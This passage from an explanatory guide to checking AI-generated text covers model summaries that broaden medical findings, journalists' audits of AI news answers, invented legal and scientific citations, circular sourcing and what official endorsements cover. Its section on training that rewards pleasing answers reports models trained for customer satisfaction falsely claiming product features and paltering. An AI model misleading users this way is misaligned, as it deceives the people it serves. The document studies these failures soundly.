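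Across all the models, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a broad conclusion were about twice those for the abstract itself. The results differed widely between models, and the instructions had a surprising effect. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The next table shows how many summaries did, first when the model was simply asked for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

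| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every one of these models except Claude, and roughly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of something often think of it, but they have not tested this. Reducing the randomness of a model's word choices to its minimum cut the odds by 76% compared with a more typical setting. Telling a model to be accurate is therefore no evidence that it was, and an official who has done so still has to compare the texts.

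In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a trial had found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarized this in one sentence, which called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in this group. The summary leaves out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the body mass result, and adds the word "safe", which does not appear in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote.

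Human writers did better on the same material. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the 100 full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical specialists summarise new research for other doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, while the specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Specialists writing for colleagues set a high standard. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate and might have done no better than the models.

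The coders compared each summary with the original text and did not ask whether the evidence might have justified a wider conclusion, so these numbers measure broadened wording rather than false statements. Some of the changes they counted, such as "did not" becoming "does not", would often be harmless. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since released many others. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, but summaries from Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect in any version, so a model's age or reputation is a poor guide to what it will do with a given text. No one asked the models to exaggerate, and nothing suggests that anyone intended them to. A person who published such a summary without opening the article would be negligent.

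### How readers take an unquantified sentence

Broad wording would do little harm if readers discounted it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The participants were 192 laypeople (people with no more than an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, answered the same questions in 50 separate chats each. The people and the models rated one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales for how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Each of the 18 conclusions had a generic version ("statins reduce..."), a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

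Across all groups, participants rated the generics as applying more widely than either alternative, by about a third of a point. Psychologists rated the generics about a third of a point narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about half a point narrower. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowing the particular field matters more than having a scientific education. A specialist can thus write "the drug shortens hospital stays" with a modest, average effect in mind, and be sincerely surprised when the public reads the claim more broadly.

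ChatGPT-5 rated the generics a quarter of a point broader in scope and a full point more credible than laypeople did. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them about half a point broader and 0.7 points more credible. When the researchers asked how best to report a treatment result, 64% of the people with a preference chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 chats, and its stated reason was often that the wording was confident and direct. These ratings fit the earlier finding that models turn limited results into general ones, and may help explain it, though they do not reveal beliefs.

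The past-tense versions scored slightly higher for credibility than the generics, even though scientists sometimes fear that careful wording will make readers trust them less. A writer can therefore report what happened in a trial without sounding evasive. But the past tense only partly solves the problem, because laypeople still took past-tense conclusions to apply much more widely than the specialists did. Someone who reads "The drug shortened stays in the trial" won't learn about the kidney patients unless the next sentence mentions them.

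The experiment is limited because participants saw single sentences without an article around them, and the differences between groups of people were fractions of a point. Peters and colleagues also could not fully separate how broad a sentence sounded from how widely readers believed the finding applied. The results support the view that under-specified wording leads lay readers to infer more than a specialist would, but they do not show how often this leads to worse decisions.

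### What journalists found in AI news answers

News answers from AI assistants lose detail in much the same way as scientific summaries. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest tests of these answers, covering 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the EBU and 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

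The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Copilot gave the shortest answers, and 23% of them lacked necessary context, compared with around 10% for each of the other three assistants. Among answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, including altered words and quotations that the journalists could not find anywhere.

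The individual cases show what each feature of the comparison can catch:

- **Compared with what.** ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about one in nine. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Both of ChatGPT's numbers appear in the source, so a checker who only searched for them would have passed the sentence.
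- **How certain.** After the earthquake in Myanmar, Gemini wrote that the US Geological Survey had estimated that the death toll could exceed 10,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the survey's forecasting model had put the chance of a toll between 10,000 and 100,000 at 35%.
- **When.** ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, they had begun the new investigation while his appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer considered the error unfair to the police.
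- **With what exceptions.** Asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot left out the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had caused a significant delay to the work.

Correcting the weather claim carelessly would create a new error. The figure of 25 out of 29 cannot be applied to all 219 events, because nobody had studied the other 190 closely enough to know. An accurate sentence needs to include all three numbers: 25, 29 and 219.

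The figures have limitations. The journalists worked for broadcasters that lose readers to AI assistants, they knew which assistant had written each answer, and they did not mark human-written news answers by the same standard. The proportion of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across participants, and some of that spread probably reflects how strictly they judged. The examples are better evidence than the headline percentage because anyone can check them against the cited article. The audit did not investigate intent, and each of these cases can be explained without a deliberate act.

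Assistants had also been improving. In the BBC's part of the exercise, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, and the share lacking context fell from 22% to 13%. The comparison is rough because the two rounds were about six months apart and used partly different versions of the products. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures in July 2026, when 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news.

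*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a newer test in which the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard questioned AI assistants about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a planted falsehood is a different skill from reporting a true article with its limits intact, so an assistant that does one well may not do the other well.

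Where a detail appears in the source may affect whether a model omits it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, a 2025 paper on bias in generated summaries, reports that models' summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than its middle or end. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The beginning of a news article usually deserves more space in a summary, but research papers tend to put their limitations near the end, so a checker has good reason to read that part first.

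### Training that rewards pleasing answers

Training may be part of the explanation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers they rated highly. If raters prefer answers that please them at the time, the model can learn to please them even when that makes its answers less accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The paper measures four forms of it, including paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. For example, a seller palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk.

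Their main experiment simulated a shop where a customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. An AI assistant had more information about the products. The researchers ran 3,600 scenarios, varying whether this information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or was inconclusive. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

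When the product lacked the feature, one of the models claimed it was there in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information left the matter open, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. What the model told the customer also became much less closely tied to its internal probabilities, which the researchers estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the model had not become confused. In the same shop, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, while more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating after training.

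Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of wording harmed customers, based on the choices the customers made afterwards. The harm from paltering nearly doubled after training, making it the most harmful of the four kinds they measured. Weasel words such as "many experts say" did a little harm before training and no measurable harm after it. One possible reason is that people notice an obvious hedge and discount it, as participants in the generics study did with "might", whereas a true sentence that leaves out the crucial fact has no hedge to alert them.

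It is uncertain how far this applies to the models people now use. The before-and-after comparison involved two small, old models and a training target that made the conflict between pleasing and informing unusually sharp. On two other sets of questions, the increases were much smaller, between about 4% and 10%. Another model did the classifying. It agreed with the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, but those judges often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can produce misleading wording, but not how much of it any particular commercial model has learned.

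The researchers also tested commercial models of the time, instructing them to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. All four kinds of misleading wording increased, and unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering. A reader comparing a company chatbot's answer with its source should therefore look first for facts that are inconvenient to the company.

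Liang and colleagues call a model's unfounded positive claims "deception." A judge or an editor should be careful with that word, because the experiment identifies a training pressure, not a person who wanted to mislead a particular customer. A developer who knew of such a tendency and released the model without warning might well be negligent, but calling the developer deceptive would require evidence of what its staff knew and intended.

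### Deciding which omissions matter

Every summary omits something, so a check that counted every omission would fail them all. The check needs to count only the missing details that would change what the summary's reader does. The notice about the drug also leaves out the names of the hospitals, the colour of the tablets and the method the statisticians used, but nobody is worse off without them.

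The kidney result easily passes the test for the pharmacist. She has an 80-year-old patient with failing kidneys, and she would probably hesitate to recommend the drug if she knew that the trial had found no benefit in such patients. The size of the effect matters most to the hospital manager, who plans beds differently for a saving of 14 hours than for one of several days. The sponsor matters to anyone deciding whether to act on this trial alone or wait for an independent one. The confidence interval might not change what a patient's daughter does after reading the notice, but it could affect whether a health service buys the drug. Because the answer depends on the reader, a checker has to name a reader before applying the test. If a text will reach several kinds of reader, she should choose the one with the most to lose.

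Many people who read the news don't act on it. For them, a checker can adjust the test by asking whether the missing information would change how they answer a question about the subject. Someone who had read only that climate change intensified 25 of 219 weather events would say that it rarely does so. If she also knew that researchers had examined only 29 of those events, she would say that climate change intensified most of the ones they examined.

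A writer who wants to drop an awkward fact can abuse this test, because he can always claim that the fact would have made no difference. That claim is harder to make once he has written down who the reader is and what she has to decide. If it is still unclear whether the detail matters, it should go in, because an unnecessary clause takes only a few seconds to read, while leaving out a necessary one may mean a patient misses her treatment. Time also limits how many sentences anyone can check this way. Journalists in the EBU and BBC audit reported that a single answer could take them several hours, so it makes sense to begin with the sentences that somebody will act on.

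Lack of space seldom justifies omitting such details. The ministry could have published this sentence, which is 27 words longer than its original: "In a manufacturer-funded trial of 240 inpatients over 65, the median stay was 5.4 days with the drug and 6.0 without it, and the trial found no benefit in the 60 patients with kidney disease."

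## Following the references back

A claim can match its source exactly and still be wrong, because the source may be mistaken or may only repeat an earlier document. The third check therefore follows each reference back to first-hand evidence. For a drug trial, that means records made by people who saw the patients. For a point of law, it means the judgment or statute itself. The checker asks five questions, in this order:

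1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Does it contain the quotation or figure?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Does it still stand, or has somebody corrected, retracted or overruled it?
5. Where did its author get the information?

Suppose the ministry's notice about the invented drug trial had a footnote to the trial report. A pharmacist could look up the report, find the two median stays, see that the benefit did not extend to patients with kidney disease, and check the journal's website for a correction. She would then learn that the figures came from discharge dates that ward staff recorded. She can't see those records, but she knows how to reach the investigators, who can, so she can reasonably stop there.

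### Why a citation reassures people who never open it

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also persuade them that checking is unnecessary. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this on 303 people recruited online in March 2024 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, AAAI 2025). Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences.

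The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants who saw citations got links relevant to the answer, while others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. An answer about the distance to the Moon might link to a page about sales software. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and its web address showed only when a participant moved the mouse over it.

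People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. The only direct comparison in the text covers random citations that participants had checked. Answers with those citations averaged 7.55 for trust, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, which is not a significant difference. Random citations may well reassure people who don't check them.

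Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. Moving the mouse over a citation number counted as checking, so the share who read a cited page was probably even smaller. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, in line with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting somebody means not monitoring them. But checking could also have lowered trust, since an irrelevant web address is a good reason to trust an answer less. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because participants chose when to check.

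ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers' software then searched Google for pages that resembled it. Even the relevant links were therefore not the sources of the answers, though they can help a reader test them.

### Does the work exist?

Courts keep the best public record of invented references, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited in a brief and judges explain their findings in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a database. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

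The database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

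The total includes only cases in which a judge noticed false references and wrote about them. It can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings had no false references. Recorded cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though decisions that Charlotin finds later could raise that. He credits better AI tools for the decline and told Robert that he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem overall. The overall rate is little help to a judge with one doubtful brief, but she can look up a case in less than a minute.

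In one English example, Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for an alleged offence when he was 11. Her written record cited a 2024 Court of Appeal case, *R v J*, three times. The boy's lawyers looked for the case after the CPS disclosed the record in October, and both sides soon agreed that it did not exist. Dhillon said that she had meant a real House of Lords case from 2009, *R v JTB*. The boy's barrister replied that the legal propositions in the record were not in that case either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the High Court's judgment of 29 October, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*.

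The judges called Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. In their view, the outcome depended on whether the principles she had applied were wrong in law, and they rejected the criticisms of those principles. Similarly, a checker who finds an invented reference has removed one support for a claim but has not shown that the claim is false. Whoever made the claim then has to find real support or withdraw it.

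Nobody has shown that Dhillon meant to deceive, and failing to open the cited case would explain the error. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) points out that the judgment does not mention artificial intelligence. The CPS attributed the mistake to legal research on the internet, and the Guardian said it understood that the case came from an AI summary in the search results. The court could decide the point without settling how the citation arose.

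The same was true of Bandla, a former solicitor whose submissions to the High Court cited at least 27 cases that his regulator could not find. He denied using AI and blamed Google searches, but admitted that he had never read the judgments. He did not withdraw or correct the references after learning that they were fictitious. The court struck out his appeal and, according to Charlotin's summary, considered his conduct deliberate or grossly negligent.

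Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The judge warned about relying on AI output without verifying it, which is carelessness rather than fraud.

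Checking that a work exists is usually quick, but it can go wrong in several ways:

- **The numbers may lead to a different work.** A brief in Hawaii cited *Greenspan v. Greenspan* with a volume and page for each of two series of law reports. Both references led to other, real cases, and there was no Hawaiian case of that name.
- **A real work may have the wrong label.** In *Concord v. Anthropic*, an expert cited an article that existed, but Claude had supplied a false title and attribution. A checker who searched only for the title could have concluded that somebody had made up the article.
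- **A search may find the name of a fake.** *R v J* now appears in a genuine High Court judgment, because the judges had to discuss it. A checker needs to open the decision itself, since a page that mentions it proves nothing.
- **The research tool may be unreliable.** UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI legal research tools gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%, although these tools look up documents before they answer.

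A cited source that fits the argument perfectly deserves particular attention, because a model can invent a reference to suit the argument, without the awkward facts of a real case. In a Mississippi case in Charlotin's database, the judge became suspicious because some of the cases the plaintiff cited were much more to the point than the rest.

Science has the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were spread thinly across many papers but were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly, among small teams and early-career authors, and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Preprint moderators and journals'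 publication checks caught only a fraction of them.

The invented references tended to credit already prominent scholars, so recognising an author's name is no substitute for finding the paper. Because the audit measured references, it doesn't show what any author intended. But listing a paper without ever opening it is at least careless, because a reference implies that the writer consulted the work.

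### Does it contain the words, and does it support the claim?

Many checkers stop too early, as soon as they find that a cited work exists. Hicks works for Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. She says explicitly that the tool shows only that a case exists and where to read it. Somebody still has to read the case to learn whether it supports the point it is cited for.

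A quotation is easier to test than a paraphrase, because it is either in the document or it isn't. In *An v. Archblock*, decided in April 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion to make the other side hand over documents, a process American lawyers call discovery. The motion quoted a real case, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, as stating that parties cannot decide on their own to stop discovery. The quoted sentence was not in *Deutsch*, which concerned a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find it in any other case. The motion also cited a second real decision to support a point about discovery, but that decision had nothing to do with discovery.

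Another Delaware case before the same judge, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows why a checker has to test a quotation's wording separately from whether the source supports the claim. The dispute was about paying legal fees in advance. The judge, Lori Will (2026), described the events in an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January, and five days later the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He also filed a corrected version.

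The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, for the principle that the personal finances of fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always align with the interests of the companies they serve. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain this principle. Without quotation marks, the sentence was no longer presented as the court's words, so a search for the exact phrase could no longer prove it false. But Rollo was still committed to the claim about the law without being entitled to it, because the court had not expressed that view.

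Rollo then insisted in a letter that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the defendants should have raised the matter with him before telling the judge. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She also held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal or a program.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. Brinsa also reports that the court's final opinion, of 13 November, ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm. Haste and misplaced reliance on others would explain the first brief. The correction is harder to excuse, because by then he knew the passages were unreliable. But the July order did not find that he meant to deceive, and if he believed his argument was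 sound, he might have thought only the quotations were wrong.

Asking the model to repair its own references doesn't solve the problem either. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an American lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions or misrepresented them. The lawyer had believed the output was accurate, so this was negligence, but he trusted it despite already having proof that the draft was unreliable.

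In the clearest case of deception, the lie was about where the errors came from. A US federal prosecutor filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. When the court ordered the government to respond, he told it that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The original errors may have been careless, but the misleading explanation was deliberate. As Brinsa recounts, the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers, found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour.

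Citations in AI search answers fail the same tests. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus Research checked 1,826 of Perplexity's citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies. It found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the figures in question. Citations about who ran a company did worst, with 44.3% passing. The group is little known and the subject is narrow, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to other topics. A page that won't open may also have been sound when the system read it, but the reader still can't use it to verify anything.

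### Does it still stand?

A real, accurately quoted work can lose its authority after publication. Higher courts overturn judgments, journals retract papers, and agencies replace guidance. The reference still looks the same, and so does the page it leads to unless the publisher has added a notice. For example, anyone who cited the 2025 Arizona sentencing as proof that courts accept AI-generated messages from the dead would have to account for the later appeal ruling that threw out the sentence.

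This error is difficult to see from the text alone. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on court decisions that other courts had overturned. Their training material includes many textbooks, briefs and articles that treat such a decision as good law, and perhaps only one or two documents showing that it was overturned. Lawyers check for this with a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision. The established citators require a subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one. For a scientific paper, the checker should start with the publisher's page, because copies elsewhere may lack the retraction notice.

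The ministry's notice could fail here too. If a larger trial in 2026 had found that stays were no shorter, the 2024 report would still support the figure of 5.4 days, but a notice that relied on it alone would mislead. An official who wrote the notice before the second trial appeared would have made no mistake, although the ministry ought to update the page.

### Where did the source get its information?

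Even a genuine, current and relevant source may have no first-hand evidence behind it. The checker therefore asks what each source's author saw or measured and what they took from someone else. This risk has grown because people can now produce many pages cheaply, and AI search systems may select those pages as evidence.

For example, in the second audit in The AI Downside's report, Trellner Research found three linked web domains that had generated 215,128 pages recommending the "best software" for various purposes, aimed at AI search engines. The network had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. Someone evidently built the pages to attract citations, but that doesn't show that any particular recommendation was false or that its publisher knew it was. A reader who sees three such pages listed as references could think three reviewers had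 tried the software, when possibly nobody had.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin propaganda in many languages, and estimates of its influence on chatbots vary widely. In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the material was unverified or disputed.

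The two figures measure different things. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had published, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its figure also counts any repetition of a story, even if the chatbot found it elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues, whose estimate is lower, suggest that chatbots draw on these sites mainly where reliable pages on a subject are scarce. If so, checkers need to do more work tracing claims back to their sources when the subject is obscure. Both results describe models from 2025, and in the newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked the false stories put to them. The publishers of such stories may intend to deceive, but it is disputed whether they set out to influence chatbots in particular.

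A model might protect its users by giving less weight to sources with something to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* In controlled experiments borrowed from cognitive science, models discounted advice from biased sources much as people do. With sponsored online adverts, which are closer to what a model finds when it searches the web, their judgments matched a rational standard much less closely, partly because of distracting details. A prompt that drew attention to the source's intentions and incentives helped considerably. Models can therefore discount biased sources, but a reader can't assume that a model has done so. A summary of the drug trial may give equal weight to the manufacturer's press release and an independent review, and a reader would have to open both to notice.

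Tracing a claim can also lead in a circle. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a bridge's construction, a blogger copies the year, an encyclopedia cites the blog, and the model later cites the encyclopedia. Each reference is real and supports the claim, yet nobody looked at a record of the bridge. Such circles are older than language models, and Wikipedia's editors have long had to watch for them. A model-written encyclopedia shortens the loop. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia, whose articles come from xAI's Grok model, nine times in tests with more than a dozen questions. These citations don't prove that the facts were wrong or that anyone planned this, but a reader who follows them reaches another model's output and has to keep tracing the claim.

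The best way to detect circular references is to compare publication dates. The checker lists the pages that make the claim from earliest to latest and looks at the first. If its author cites an observation, a document or a named witness, the references lead back to a source. If not, the later pages that repeat the claim add no evidence for it.

### Why trust should pass along a chain, and often doesn't

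In Moldoveanu and Baum's formal model, a hearer would have no need to trace anything, because trust passes from one speaker to the next without loss. Suppose that A trusts B's integrity and B trusts C's. As before, trusting a speaker's integrity means knowing that he asserts something if and only if he knows it. Let Q stand for "C asserts P if and only if C knows P." The argument then runs as follows:

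1. B trusts C, which means that B knows Q.
2. A trusts B about everything relevant, so B asserts Q if and only if B knows it, and A knows this.
3. B knows Q, so B asserts it. A hears the assertion and concludes that B knows Q.
4. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Q is true, and A now knows it. But knowing Q is what it means to trust C.

The same reasoning extends to D, E and any number of further speakers, so A ends up trusting the last of them as firmly as A trusts B. The argument works only if A and B know these things, and real hearers seldom do, so small doubts accumulate along the chain. People also trust each other only on particular subjects. A hospital manager may rightly rely on her pharmacist about drugs without relying on the pharmacist's choice of statisticians.

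The assumption that fails most often is that speakers assert only what they know. Earlier in 2026, the CPS admitted citing invented cases in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures reports that two non-existent authorities first appeared in a CPS document setting out its grounds for opposing the appeal, and that a junior barrister repeated them in later submissions. A judge who trusted the barrister would have inferred that the barrister knew the cases were real, but the barrister had repeated them without checking. The errors came to light before the hearing and, as Rose notes, did not affect the judgment. Each person's reliance on the one before is enough to explain what happened, and there is no sign of an attempt to deceive.

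The model's other assumption, that speakers pass on everything relevant they know, breaks down whenever somebody shortens a text. Suppose each retelling keeps a given qualification with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it survives five retellings is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So even if each writer keeps the exception for kidney patients nine times in ten, the last reader has about a four in ten chance of never seeing it. If the original had three qualifications and each was kept or dropped independently, all three would reach her about 21% of the time. For a single qualification to have a 90% chance of lasting through five steps, each writer would have to keep it about 98% of the time.

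The figure of 0.9 is an illustration, and real losses are not independent. Writers are likely to drop a long or technical qualification early, but they may keep one that makes the story more interesting through every retelling. The calculation also assumes that each writer works only from the previous version. Anyone in the chain who opens the trial report can restore the exception, and the calculation then starts again. Checking the original is therefore more useful than comparing two late versions, since both may have lost the same words.

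### Counting reports that share an origin

Tracing references also shows how much evidence several matching reports provide together. Suppose a pharmacist thinks there is a 20% chance that a new drug causes dizziness, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then reads a hospital's report of dizzy patients and judges that such a report is five times as likely to appear if the drug causes dizziness as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies her odds by 5, to 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25/2.25, or about 56%.

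If five hospitals observed their own patients and reported separately, each report would multiply the odds by 5:

0.25 × 5⁵ = 781.25, which is a probability of 781.25 ÷ 782.25 ≈ 99.9%

But perhaps only one hospital observed anything, and a newspaper, a patients' charity, a blog and a chatbot repeated its report. The copies would have appeared whether or not the hospital was right, so the probability stays at 56%.

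| Reports she has read | If all are independent | If all copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 86% | 56% |
| 3 | 97% | 56% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% |

A pharmacist who mistakes the copies for separate observations will be almost certain of a claim that is only slightly more likely to be true than false. This can happen even if none of the five pages contains an error and nobody planned it.

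Many real cases fall in between. If two of the pages go back to one hospital and three to another, the pharmacist has two reports and a probability of 86%. A copy also adds some evidence if its writer did some checking, such as by telephoning the ward and speaking to a nurse who had seen the patients. The number 5 is a judgment about the original report, and it is too high for a planted page. Somebody who is paid to publish a warning about a rival's drug will publish it whether or not the drug causes dizziness. His report therefore multiplies the odds by about 1, and two hundred thousand more like it would leave the probability at 20%.

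## Checking what an official endorsement covers

Readers who trace a claim to its sources often stop when they reach a document with an official name on it. The fourth check is to find out what the institution examined before putting its name on the document. A ministry's imprint, a consultancy's logo and a journal's peer review are all forms of institutional certification, and each looks the same whether the institution checked the document thoroughly, hurriedly or not at all.

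### How a name replaces a check

Certification saves a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 hospital pharmacists read the ministry's notice about the invented drug, and the trial report behind it takes two hours to read. It would take them 2,000 hours in total to each read the report, but one official can read it for all of them in two. The pharmacists are right to rely on him as long as he reads it. If he doesn't, probably nobody has, because each pharmacist skipped the report believing he had read it.

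Readers can come to trust text that nobody reviewed because other text from the same source was reviewed. Suppose 10 of every 100 draft notices contain a serious error, and a proper review corrects 8 of them. Readers learn to expect an error in about 2 notices out of 100. If half the drafts start going out unread, the reviewed half will contain about 1 error and the unread half about 5, for a total of 6 in 100. Readers now face three times the risk they are used to, and they can't tell from a notice whether anyone reviewed it.

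Language models make this more likely because they speed up drafting more than reading. An office that used to write 20 notices a month may be able to write 60, but whoever signs them still needs two hours to read each trial report.

A government that publishes a consultancy's report hasn't necessarily checked its references. Officials may assume that a large firm has already verified them, while the firm may expect the officials to query anything doubtful. A reader who sees both names could believe that both checked the references when only one or neither did.

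### What to ask the institution

Four questions usually show how much an endorsement is worth:

1. **Who reviewed the text?** The answer should be a person or a named team, and the reviewer should know the subject.
2. **Did they open the sources?** Someone who read only the draft can judge whether it is clear and consistent, but not whether its figures are right.
3. **What does the fine print disclaim?** A report may carry a firm's name on the cover and a warning inside not to rely on it.
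4. **Who can withdraw the endorsement?** If nobody can correct or remove the document, it will go on lending credibility to its errors.

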